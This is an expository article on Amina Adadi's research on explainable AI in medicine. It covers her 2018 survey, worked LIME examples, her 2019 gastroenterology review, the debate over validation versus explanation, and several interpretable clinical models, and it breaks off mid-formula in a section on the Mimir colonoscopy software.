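# Amina Adadi's work on explainable AI in medicine

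## Explainable AI and the 2018 survey

Amina Adadi is a Moroccan computer scientist best known for a 2018 survey of explainable AI (XAI), the research that aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The survey, Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, draws on 381 papers and has 3,869 citations on the paper index Scinapse. Its application areas include medicine, transport, criminal justice, finance and the military. Much of what Adadi has published since is about medicine.

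Amina Adadi's first medical paper was *Gastroenterology Meets Machine Learning* (April 2019), a review written with Safae Adadi, who worked in the gastroenterology service of the university hospital in Fez, and Mohammed Berrada. Amina Adadi and Berrada followed it with a short chapter, *Explainable AI for Healthcare* (April 2020). When these works appeared, both worked at the Computer and Interdisciplinary Physics Laboratory of Sidi Mohamed Ben Abdellah University in Fez. The dblp bibliography page *Amina Adadi* also lists a 2022 review of reviews on AI and COVID-19, and a 2024 paper with Ghita Amrani and Berrada on detecting epileptic seizures from EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The same three people published a second seizure model in *An Attention Mechanism-Based Interpretable Model for Epileptic Seizure Detection and Localization*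 (2025). By November 2025 Amina Adadi taught at the École Supérieure de Technologie in Meknès and Berrada was a professor at the National School of Applied Sciences in Fez, according to the jury list for Amrani's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Self-Supervised Deep Neural Network for Epileptic Seizure Detection and Localization* (2025), which Berrada supervised and Adadi examined.

### Black boxes and short trees

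Suppose a clinic sorts patients with a cough by two questions. Is the patient's blood oxygen level below 92%? If not, is their temperature above 39°C? A "yes" to either sends the patient for an X-ray. This is a decision tree, and a nurse can follow it, see which answer determined the decision, and object if that answer was wrong.

A deep neural network can take in the same two measurements and a hundred others. It passes them through many layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds them up, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. One prediction can take millions of these operations. An engineer can print every weight, but no single weight stands for "fever", because the effect of temperature runs through thousands of sums and mixes with everything else in each of them. Researchers call such a network a black-box model because people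 cannot follow its path from input to output. Depth is a large part of the difficulty. Adadi and Berrada note that people can still read something from the weights when a network has only one layer.

The tree counts as an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly, because it is short. A tree with four thousand branches would be no easier to follow than the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make the same point in *Why Should I Trust You?* about linear models, which add up weighted inputs. If hundreds or thousands of inputs matter to a prediction, they argue, nobody will understand it, even if every weight is visible. They add that interpretability also depends on the reader, since a machine learning specialist may understand a small network of probabilities, while a layperson would prefer a handful of weighted factors.

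### Why anyone wants an explanation

Adadi and Berrada give four reasons for wanting explanations, and acknowledge that these reasons overlap. People may need to justify a decision, especially a surprising one, to the person it affects or to a regulator. They may want to control a system by finding its flaws before they cause harm. They may want to improve it, which is easier if they know why it produced a given output. They may also hope to discover something new. If a program plays Go better than any human, its strategy is worth learning, and so could be an unknown pattern that a model has found in biology.

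These aims call for different explanations. A patient who asks why the hospital sent her home wants a reason she can evaluate, while an engineer looking for a bug wants to know what the model computed, even if it is messy. Zerilli (2022) observed that most XAI research focuses on justification and gives less attention to control and improvement. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, argue that incompatible goals are slowing the field. They divide it into explanations oriented to people and their values, and explanations for checking the model.

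The abstract of *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* presents XAI as a promising way to improve trust in AI systems. But the survey also describes an experiment that gives reason for caution. Researchers varied how many inputs a model used and whether people could see inside it. People who had a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they did not trust it significantly more, and their own prediction errors were not significantly different.

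Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, questioned the value of explanations, objecting that humans are not very good at explaining their decisions either and that one can judge an AI system by watching its outputs over time. Adadi and Berrada partly agree. They write that explanations take money and effort, and that the need for them depends on how opaque the system is and how much error its users can tolerate. By these criteria, medicine has one of the greatest needs for explanation, because diagnostic errors do more harm than badly chosen advertisements. This position is more modest than the one in their abstract, which calls XAI "the sine qua non for AI to continue making steady progress".

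Their main medical example is also the best answer to Norvig. In the mid-1990s researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients needed to be admitted to hospital. It was far more accurate than the classical statistical methods, but extensive testing showed that it had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk and would have kept asthmatic patients out of hospital. The pattern was real, because doctors had given asthmatic patients with pneumonia intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Comparing the network's outputs with the hospital's records would not have exposed the fault, since these patients did do better in the records. Somebody had to see that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk, and know enough medicine to recognize the danger.

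### Kinds of explanation

One option is to avoid black-box models. For pneumonia risk, researchers later built a generalized additive model, which gives each measurement its own curve and adds up the results, so a doctor can see whether asthma raises or lowers the predicted risk. Adadi and Berrada consider an interpretable model like this sufficient if it is accurate enough for the task and has a reasonably small number of parts. A common concern is that simpler models are less accurate. When a task seems to require a complex model, the alternative is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training.

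Explanations can be global, covering a whole model, or local, covering a single prediction. Global explanations suit decisions about populations, such as a policy on drug consumption, but they are hard to produce for a model with many parameters. A doctor treating one patient usually wants a local explanation.

Methods also differ in whether they depend on the type of model. Some use the internals of one particular type. Others, which Adadi and Berrada call model-agnostic, use only a model's inputs and outputs, so a hospital could replace its model and keep its explanation method. Amrani's thesis uses both attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much each part of the input counts, and SHAP, a model-agnostic method that divides a prediction among the inputs. The drawback is that many model-agnostic methods explain a simple substitute for the black box, and as Adadi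 and Berrada point out, no theory guarantees that the substitute represents the original.

### How LIME works

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near that case. In their opening example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor then decides whether to believe the prediction.

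The explanation of a case *x* is the solution to this problem:

$$\min_{g \in G} \; \big[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\big]$$

Here *f* is the black box and *g* is a candidate from a family *G* of simple models, such as linear ones. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly *g* reproduces the outputs of *f* near *x*, and $\pi_x$ defines "near" by giving closer cases more weight. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights in a linear model. LIME selects the *g* that minimises the sum of $\mathcal{L}$ and $\Omega(g)$.

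The method first rewrites the case as a list of components that are present or absent. These are words in a text, patches of similar pixels in an image, or perhaps findings in a patient. It then makes many altered copies with random components switched off, runs *f* on each copy, weights each copy by its closeness to the original, and fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues cap the explanation at a fixed number of components, *K*, which is equivalent to an infinite penalty on longer explanations. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

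An invented patient with two findings, fever and cough, illustrates the arithmetic. Model A gives this patient a 0.80 probability of pneumonia. That would fall to 0.50 without the fever, 0.70 without the cough, and 0.40 without either. Model B also gives 0.80, but its output changes only when both findings are present.

| Findings present | Model A | Linear fit to A | Model B | Linear fit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
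| Fever and cough | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Cough only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Fever only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

For model A, taking away the fever costs 0.30 whether or not the patient coughs (0.80 to 0.50, or 0.70 to 0.40). Taking away the cough costs 0.10 either way. So the fit is

$$g(z) = 0.40 + 0.30\,z_1 + 0.10\,z_2$$

where $z_1$ is 1 if the fever is present and 0 if not, and $z_2$ does the same for the cough. It matches the black box at all four points. The explanation is "fever 0.30, cough 0.10", and it is right. If the doctor wants only one finding, LIME keeps the fever; with all four combinations weighted equally, the best fit becomes $0.45 + 0.30\,z_1$, which is off by 0.05 everywhere. That is the trade between accuracy and brevity that the penalty term controls.

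No straight-line formula can express Model B's rule that the symptoms raise the probability only when both are present. The best one, again with equal weighting, is $0.30 + 0.20\,z_1 + 0.20\,z_2$, which gives the explanation "fever 0.20, cough 0.20". A doctor would take this to mean that without the fever the probability would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, but it would fall to 0.40. The doctor would also suppose that a cough on its own adds something, when in this model it adds nothing. Medicine has many such interactions, for instance between two drugs that are dangerous only when taken together.

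The weights for model B also depend on how much each version of the case counts in the fit, a setting unrelated to the patient. If the original case counts fully, a copy with one finding removed counts half, and the copy with neither counts a quarter, each finding gets a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.20, even though the black box has not changed. The setting does not affect model A's weights, because the fit is exact.

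Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They propose measuring how well *g* matches *f* on the altered copies and showing the user the result. For model B with equal weighting, the error would be 0.10 at every point. Seeing that figure ought to make a doctor suspicious, while a chart showing only two equal bars would not.

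### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Model A's explanation is faithful, and model B's is much less so. Only a complete description of a model could be perfectly faithful, so Ribeiro and colleagues ask for a weaker property called local fidelity, which requires the explanation to match the model's behaviour around the case in question. Local fidelity doesn't support conclusions about the model as a whole, because a finding that decides one patient's prediction may hardly matter for most others.

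Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a human expert. A faithful explanation can be implausible, and useful for that reason. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out examples correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were in the atheism class. No reader would accept these words as reasons, so the explanation revealed a defect in the data that the accuracy score did not show.

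The opposite case is more dangerous in a hospital. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome, as might happen if a specialist clinic numbered its own patients in one block. A model could learn to rely almost entirely on that number, while its design team lets the explanations mention only symptoms. LIME then switches the symptoms off and on while the ID stays fixed. The output barely changes, so the symptoms get tiny weights, but the screen still ranks them and shows "fever, cough" at the top, which a doctor would find sensible. The model barely uses either symptom, and its predictions would fail at another hospital with other ID numbers.

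Ribeiro and colleagues argue that doctors can use what they already know to accept or reject a prediction once they see the reasons for it. This works for the newsgroup classifier but not for the patient IDs, where the doctor is judging reasons that the model did not use. Asking experts whether an explanation looks right, or comparing it with what they marked themselves, tests its plausibility. To test its faithfulness, researchers have to change the inputs named in the explanation and check whether the model's output changes as expected.

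## The 2019 gastroenterology review: why accurate models stay out of clinics

In a capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a tiny camera that films the digestive tract, and someone then has to examine the images. By 2018, researchers had trained models to find bleeding and polyps in these images, to stage liver disease and to predict who would survive cancer surgery. Adadi and colleagues reviewed this work in 2019. They found that very few of the models had reached clinics after two decades of publications, and they tried to explain why.

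### The 88 studies

Adadi and colleagues searched Medline and Scopus for papers up to October 2018 and found 2,768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant titles, they screened 511 abstracts, assessed 166 full texts and kept 88 studies. Each study had to be in an indexed journal, accessible in full, and written in English or French. It had to apply at least one machine learning technique to gastroenterology alone, which excluded, for example, a paper on cancers of the liver, lung and breast. It also had to present empirical work, report the model's performance, and identify the data used to train and validate it.

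Adadi and colleagues then scored each study on nine questions, including whether its aims were clear, whether its evaluation measures were valid and whether its findings supported its conclusion. A "yes" earned one point and a "partially" half a point. They would have excluded any study with a total of 3 or less, but none scored that low. None of the questions was about whether anyone had tried the model at a second hospital.

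Reported accuracies ran from 80% to 99%. The highest, 99.17%, came from a neural network that sorted images of colorectal tissue into three types, from benign growth to carcinoma. The reviewers attach little meaning to ranking the models by accuracy, since the studies tackled different problems with different data. Another network predicted survival one and three years after surgery for oesophageal cancer with 88% accuracy, and that may well be harder than classifying tissue images.

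Accuracy can also mislead when one outcome is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A model that labels everyone healthy has an accuracy of 95%, because it is right about 950 patients, but it misses every cancer. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, is zero. Only 43 of the 88 studies reported sensitivity, while 53 reported accuracy or an equivalent measure.

None of the 88 studies measured interpretability, which the review mentions in a parenthesis along with speed and scalability. The reviewers go on to name opacity as a reason why clinics don't use these models, but the studies contain no measurements that could confirm it.

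### Validation, interpretation and data

Adadi and colleagues blame the low clinical use on too little validation, difficulty of interpretation, and poor or scarce data.

Adadi and her co-authors point out that researchers had run the models only in research settings. A model may behave differently in a working hospital, or do badly with patients from another region. They want internal validation, external validation (testing a model on patients from places or periods not used to build it) and then a prospective clinical trial. All this takes time and money, so few teams do it.

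Later work supports this diagnosis. Qi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, find that much of the cancer literature still relies on retrospective, single-centre or highly curated data, and that good results may worsen with other patients or scanners. They also list a 2025 study by Rosen and colleagues in which doctors used a model in patient care. The team built the model to predict colorectal cancer patients' risk of death within a year, using data on 18,403 people in a national registry, and tested it on 806 others. Doctors then used it to plan the care of 194 patients. Complications above a set severity occurred in 19.1% of cases, compared with 28.0% under standard care. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

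According to the review, machine learning finds complex patterns but cannot explain its outcomes, and people must understand how a model decides before they use it, since a clinical decision can be a matter of life and death.

The first data problem is a lack of large public datasets. A model that learns from few patients may overfit, picking up the peculiarities of those patients and failing on new ones. Rare conditions add the imbalance described above, which biases a model towards the majority class. The reviewers mention technical remedies, such as making altered copies of existing data or starting from a model trained on another task, but they give priority to sharing data freely. Sharing would also help with validation, since a team needs another hospital's records to test its model on that hospital's patients.

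They add more briefly that few gastroenterologists had training in machine learning, that physicians and computer scientists rarely worked together, and that hospitals had little money to install the tools. These practical obstacles may deserve more space. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) reports a survey of clinicians in Bangladesh on barriers to an AI system for assessing risk in pregnancy. Half named internet connectivity and half named integration with existing systems, while 14.3% named trust. However, the survey's statistics imply that only 14 clinicians took part.

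### Do accurate models have to be opaque?

According to Adadi and colleagues, the most accurate models are usually the hardest to explain. Their examples are deep networks, support vector machines and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, making each tree's contribution hard to trace. Logistic regression and single decision trees are easier to follow but, they write, usually less accurate.

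The review's own material cannot establish this, because nobody had measured interpretability and the accuracies came from different problems. One study it describes even provides some evidence against the claim. Stoean and colleagues, who were staging liver fibrosis, compressed 24 patient attributes into 6 composite ones, and accuracy fell. When they instead used a search procedure to select attributes, they reduced the number without losing accuracy. Their model was a support vector machine, which the review still counts as a black box, but the result suggests that whether simplifying a model reduces its accuracy depends on how it is simplified.

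Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the idea that medicine must choose between accuracy and interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), she argues that researchers should design interpretable models from the start, and that explaining black boxes afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. In her view, any post hoc explanation needed alongside a model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely could replace it.

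*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin wrote with David Carlson, argues that machine learning developed on tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where an occasional error does little harm, and that most people who use it never try to build an interpretable model. If that is right, many comparisons that favour the black box may match a carefully tuned network against a simple model that nobody worked hard on.

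At least one good medical example supports Rudin's side. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) note in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a stroke-prediction model published in 2015 by Letham, Rudin and others matched the most accurate algorithms and was as readable as the scoring sheets doctors already use. But Da Silva, in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, cites work showing that nothing in logic or statistics ensures that an interpretable model will be among the best for a given problem, and points out that many recent advances in medicine rely on deep learning.

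The type of data probably explains much of the disagreement. Unlike a pixel, a patient's age or glucose level means something on its own, so a short list of rules about such facts can be both readable and accurate. A trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is plausible for the 46 of the 88 gastroenterology studies that used imaging, although Rudin proposes interpretable models for images as well. The case for a trade-off looks much weaker for the 42 studies that used patient or biochemical data. Researchers in those studies could have built the best possible simple model and reported how much accuracy it lost.

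### Is validation enough?

Another view is that people don't need to understand a model before using it, only to know that it works. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that clinicians would do better to rely on rigorous validation. A heatmap can mark the part of a scan that influenced the output, but it doesn't show why that part mattered or whether it should have. Doctors supply their own explanation, which may just justify what they already wanted to do. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations are more useful for examining a model's general behaviour than for deciding about one patient.

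Da Silva compares AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed lithium and paracetamol for decades without knowing precisely how they work, because there was evidence that they worked. An AI tool can likewise go through clinical trials, ethics boards, safety regulators and professional guidelines, and each stage gives reasons for or against using it. Da Silva imagines a tool that keeps performing well on varied populations, and whose recommendations lead to better health than the average doctor's. A SHAP analysis then finds bizarre reasons for its outputs. Da Silva would investigate but keep the tool on the market. The argument covers "at least lower risk" systems, so it allows for stricter rules where a single error could kill a patient.

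The pneumonia network from the 2018 survey is a problem for this view, because a check against hospital records would have missed its fault. A prospective trial might have caught it, but only after the network had begun sending asthmatic patients home. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that developers should use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins, because trials are slow and expensive and their participants often differ from ordinary patients.

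Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a "false dichotomy". They argue that every medical model needs thorough evaluation, and that whether it also needs explaining depends on its job. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need explaining, while a tool that predicts complications might, if doctors are supposed to judge the reasons for the risk. They also dislike the comparison with drugs, and point to radiography machines, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because someone has to understand how the machine can fail.

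A model can test well and still make no significant difference in practice. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that analyses calls to an emergency line in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of these cases unaided. On past recordings, the system found more of them, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not detect significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them. Dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts, although they knew how well the system had performed.

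The alerts came without reasons or a confidence level, so a dispatcher could not easily tell a good one from a bad one. Amann and colleagues think this may have made dispatchers trust the system less, but they also mention its many false alarms in a setting where fewer than 1% of calls involve a cardiac arrest. The trial did not compare explained with unexplained alerts, so its results cannot separate the two possible causes. Supporters of validation can fairly say that the trial succeeded because it showed that the tool did not help. It also showed that a model's accuracy on recordings is the wrong thing to validate when people decide whether to act on its output.

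Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that post hoc explanations only approximate the AI model but argue that they can still help, much as idealised models help scientists. Their best evidence is a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. With heatmaps, the radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the black box alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

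The same paper lists awkward findings, including that explanation methods can produce reassuring pictures even for an untrained network. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations are often biased too, and that doctors rely on them regardless. That is a weak reason to add more bad explanations. They make a better practical suggestion, which is to require doctors to record their own judgement, or wait thirty seconds, before seeing the AI's recommendation.

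### Experiments with clinicians

Senoner's result is at the favourable end of a mixed literature. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 decision-makers. Thirteen measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. In the ten studies on trust and similar attitudes, explanations increased them in four, decreased them in three and had no effect in three.

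Some of the decreases in trust were welcome, because the explanations had exposed bad advice. In three other studies, however, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Since a rise in trust is therefore not a success in itself, Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for trust only where it is warranted. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys and simulations, and only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

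*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical imaging, reports more favorable results. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. But many of those studies compared doctors before and after they received help that could include the AI's prediction as well as the explanation. In one of them, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an explained AI system, but some or all of that gain could have come from the prediction. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers have to compare explained AI with the same AI without explanations, as Senoner's team did.

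Clinicians' trust in a system can even rise while their accuracy falls. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), 28 health professionals made breast cancer decisions in a web-based experiment that varied what the system showed them. High confidence scores raised their trust substantially, but they relied on the system too much and their diagnoses became less accurate. Low scores made them slower and less inclined to agree with the system.

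A clinician's experience also affects how much such a system helps. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network that recommends insulin doses, using records of 1,275 inpatients from one Shanghai hospital and 292 from two others. Its explanation method extends SHAP to pairs of inputs, so it can represent interactions like the one between fever and cough in model B. With the system's help, both junior and senior clinicians became more confident. The juniors also chose doses significantly more accurately, but the seniors' accuracy hardly changed.

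The way He and colleagues built the explanations calls for some caution. Three specialists reviewed them, and the engineers turned medical knowledge into penalties until the panel was satisfied. In outline, the method solves

$$\min_{\alpha} \; \big[\, \mathrm{misfit}(\alpha) + \sum_{k} \lambda_k\, C_k(\alpha) \,\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the set of weights in the explanation, the misfit measures how badly those weights reproduce the network's outputs, and $C_k$ grows as the weights break medical rule *k*. The number $\lambda_k$ sets how much that rule counts. Raising it makes the explanation more plausible, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. If the network had learned something medically absurd, as the pneumonia network did, the penalty could hide it. A junior doctor might still learn a good deal from such an explanation, since it contains what specialists would have taught anyway.

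### Who answers for an error?

Adadi and colleagues ask who is responsible when a black box gives a wrong diagnosis and no doctor was involved, but they don't answer the question. They look to bioethics, regulation and the young field of "responsible AI", which tries to build ethics into how people design and govern these systems. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and the newer AI Act adds transparency requirements.

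Elsewhere in the review they write that physicians will always make the final decision, with machine learning as a "second opinion". If so, the case in their question never arises. The usual case will be a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation or overrules a right one, and giving the doctor the final decision doesn't settle how much blame belongs to the developer or the hospital.

Clinicians may take on the responsibility without waiting for the law. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a team using a system that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. Several clinicians felt responsible for whether its predictions were correct and wanted to know which patterns it had identified, but they did not demand detailed explanations. The system gave one infant a 76% risk, while the clinicians judged the risk to be low. One clinician went back to the recording and did a further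 assessment of the child's movements, which did not go very well. The team still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

Da Silva thinks courts can assign liability without explanations. A provider who uses a tool on a population it hasn't been validated for should be liable, whether or not anyone understands how the tool works. That rule is clear, but it does not cover a doctor who uses a validated tool on the right kind of patient and still gets a wrong answer. In that case, a court would want to know whether the doctor had any way to notice the error.

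## The 2020 healthcare chapter and the medical systems it cites

Adadi and Berrada published *Explainable AI for Healthcare* a year after the gastroenterology review, as an eleven-page chapter in a Springer proceedings volume on embedded systems and AI. In the abstract, they say they will "reflect on recent investigations" into interpretability and discuss the impact on medicine. Their premise is that trust matters more in healthcare, where decisions are a matter of life and death. The 2019 review states the same premise in nearly the same words.

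The full text of *Explainable AI for Healthcare* is behind a paywall, and Springer makes only the abstract and the 18 references public. The references show what evidence Adadi and Berrada used, but not how they interpreted it. None is later than 2018, and the oldest is a 1988 survey of explanation in expert systems, which are programs that reason from hand-written rules. Some references concern uses of AI such as scheduling patients and predicting epidemics, and others are technical, including the LIME paper. The last five describe medical systems, and these are the ones that could show whether explanation works in practice.

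### Nine measurements of the heart

Cine MRI films the beating heart in slices. Zheng, Delingette and Ayache (2018), in *Explainable cardiac pathology classification on cine MRI with motion characterization*, used these films to sort people into five groups: an enlarged and weak left ventricle (dilated cardiomyopathy), thickened heart muscle, damage from a heart attack, an abnormal right ventricle, and a healthy heart. A public competition supplied 100 cases for training and 50 for testing, divided equally among the groups.

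Two neural networks do the measuring. One outlines the chambers and the muscle. The other estimates how each point has moved since the moment when the heart was fullest. From their output the software calculates nine numbers. Seven describe size and shape, including the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that a ventricle pumps out with each beat. The other two describe uneven motion, which can reveal a heart attack, because damaged muscle moves less than the muscle around it. To get them, Zheng and colleagues divided the ring of muscle in each slice into six segments and followed each one through ten moments of the heartbeat. One of the two numbers is

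$$\mathrm{RMD} = \max_i \left[\, \max_k \frac{R_{k,i}}{R_{k,0}} - \min_k \frac{R_{k,i}}{R_{k,0}} \,\right]$$

where $R_{k,i}$ is the distance of segment *k* from the centre of the cavity at moment *i*. If all the segments contract equally, RMD is zero. If one shrinks to 0.60 of its starting distance while another stays at 0.95, RMD is at least 0.35.

Four small logistic regressions then test the case in turn for an abnormal right ventricle, thickened muscle, a dilated ventricle and a heart attack. Each uses at most three of the nine numbers, and together they have 14 parameters. The last regression reduces to a single threshold that a cardiologist can check quickly. It classifies any remaining case with an ejection fraction below 0.467 as a heart attack.

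The errors are as easy to read as the successes. Patient 050 had had a heart attack, but the model chose dilated cardiomyopathy. The formula for that disease, trained on the 60 cases of dilated cardiomyopathy, heart attack and healthy hearts, is

$$0.104\,V - 0.918\,\mathrm{RMD} - 7.758\,\mathrm{TMD} - 0.321$$

where *V* is the volume left in the ventricle after it contracts, TMD measures uneven thickening, and a score of zero or more means "yes". This patient's values give 12.27 − 0.22 − 9.10 − 0.32 = 2.63. The ventricle was so large that the uneven motion could not outweigh it. Zheng and colleagues went through all five of their errors in this way and found each case somewhat ambiguous.

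Patient 060, another of the five, had also had a heart attack. That patient's values give −1.59 in the same formula, which correctly rules out dilated cardiomyopathy. The error arose in cross-validation, where the team trained each version of the model on 80 cases and tested it on the other 20, so the weights differed slightly. With only 20 people in each group, even a readable formula can change depending on which cases are used to train it.

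The model classified 95% of cases correctly in cross-validation and 47 of the 50 test cases. The best competitor, a more complicated ensemble, got all 50. When Zheng and colleagues gave the same nine numbers to a single random forest and a small neural network, these reached only 87% and 84% in cross-validation. That counts against the 2019 review's view that simpler models are usually less accurate. But the task favoured a simple model, because the competition's organisers had defined the groups largely by measurements such as an ejection fraction below 40%. The regressions were therefore partly recovering rules that people had written down. Another public dataset uses a much lower threshold for thickened muscle, so the same patient could be labelled ill in one dataset and healthy in the other.

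The final classifier is interpretable, but the two networks that feed it are black boxes. A doctor can at least check the outlines against the scan. Zheng and colleagues do not report testing the explanations with doctors.

### Who will end up on five drugs?

Older patients with several illnesses often take many drugs, which raises their risk of harmful interactions. Kocbek, Kocbek and colleagues (2018), in *Building interpretable models for polypharmacy prediction in older chronic patients*, tried to predict which patients would be prescribed at least five drugs within three months. They started with 94 million prescription entries covering all of Slovenia, plus hospital records, and selected 15,959 people with cardiovascular disease and 2,081 with type 2 diabetes. All were born before 1960, had recently begun long-term treatment and had not yet reached five drugs.

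Their model is a logistic regression that has to pay for every variable it uses:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i,\; \beta_0 + \beta^{T}x_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The first term measures how badly the weights $\beta$ predict what happened to the patients. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, and raising $\lambda$ pushes more of them to exactly zero, which removes those variables from the model. LIME also balances accuracy against brevity, but its short formula only approximates the black box, whereas this formula is the model itself and so describes exactly what the model computes.

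Kocbek and colleagues varied the maximum number of variables and measured the effect on the AUC, which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who goes on to take five drugs than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Maximum number of variables | AUC, cardiovascular disease | AUC, diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 0.750 | below 0.750 |
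| 20 | 0.875 | 0.782 |
| No limit | 0.900 | 0.808 |

A limit of twenty variables worked nearly as well as no limit, but ten were too few. There were more than a thousand candidate variables for cardiovascular disease and 678 for diabetes.

The short models were also more stable. The team trained each model 100 times on different selections of patients. With a limit of 20 variables, the cardiovascular models used 21 over all 100 runs, and 15 of those appeared every time. Without a limit, they used 389, and only 43 appeared every time. A doctor reading one of the long models would have seen a rather different list if the team had selected other patients.

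One medical doctor inspected the variables in the models with limits of 10, 20 and 50. Many of the variables agreed with earlier research. Painkillers and psycholeptics (sedatives, antipsychotics and similar drugs) appeared in every model. Surprisingly, sex had no robust association with multiple-drug use, and age mattered only in the larger cardiovascular models. Kocbek and colleagues suspect that some of the drugs indicate a move into a nursing home, where residents tend to be given more medicines, rather than worse health. They could not have suspected this from an accuracy score. However, only one doctor reviewed the variables, and the study did not test whether doctors who have the model prescribe differently.

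### Naming the parts of a mammogram network

In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) asked specialists to interpret the inner workings of black-box models. They retrained four well-known image networks to classify patches of mammograms as containing a malignant lesion or not. The images came from a public collection of 2,500 studies, and the networks' AUCs on held-out images ranged from 0.86 to 0.89.

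Each unit in such a network responds to some visual pattern. Wu and colleagues used a technique called Network Dissection, running the held-out patches through each network and collecting those that activated each unit most strongly. In a web survey, two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, all co-authors, looked through these collections and wrote down what they recognised and how it related to breast cancer.

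The team then compared 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for describing mammograms, and found that many matched its terms. One unit responded to masses with spiky edges, others to calcium deposits or dense tissue. The training labels recorded only whether cancer was present, so the networks had learned these categories without labels for them. Other units had no clear connection with cancer, and some responded to a mixture of masses and calcium deposits.

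This is a global post hoc explanation. The names are based on the patches that activate each unit most, so they don't show how much the unit affects a diagnosis. A unit that detects spiky masses could have almost no effect on the output. The experts therefore established that the units are plausible, but not whether the explanation is faithful to how the network reaches a diagnosis. Wu and colleagues also chose units partly because their top patches showed cancer, so we can't infer from the results what share of a whole network is readable.

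A follow-up, *DeepMiner* (2018), addressed part of this problem by selecting the units that most often influenced the network's decisions. At least one expert could name a medical phenomenon for 45 of the 60 units. That is encouraging, although requiring only one expert's label is a lenient standard, and no expert could name the other 15. Radiologists did not use the names to read mammograms in either study, so there is no evidence on whether the names would help them.

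### Mimir and stepwise diagnosis

Hicks, Eskeland and colleagues (2018), in *Mimir*, present open-source software for colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. A neural network flags suspicious images, and the software drafts a report that the doctor can edit. For any image, the doctor can also choose a finding, such as a polyp, and a layer of the network, and see a heatmap. The heatmap comes from Grad-CAM, a post hoc method that computes

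$$H = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

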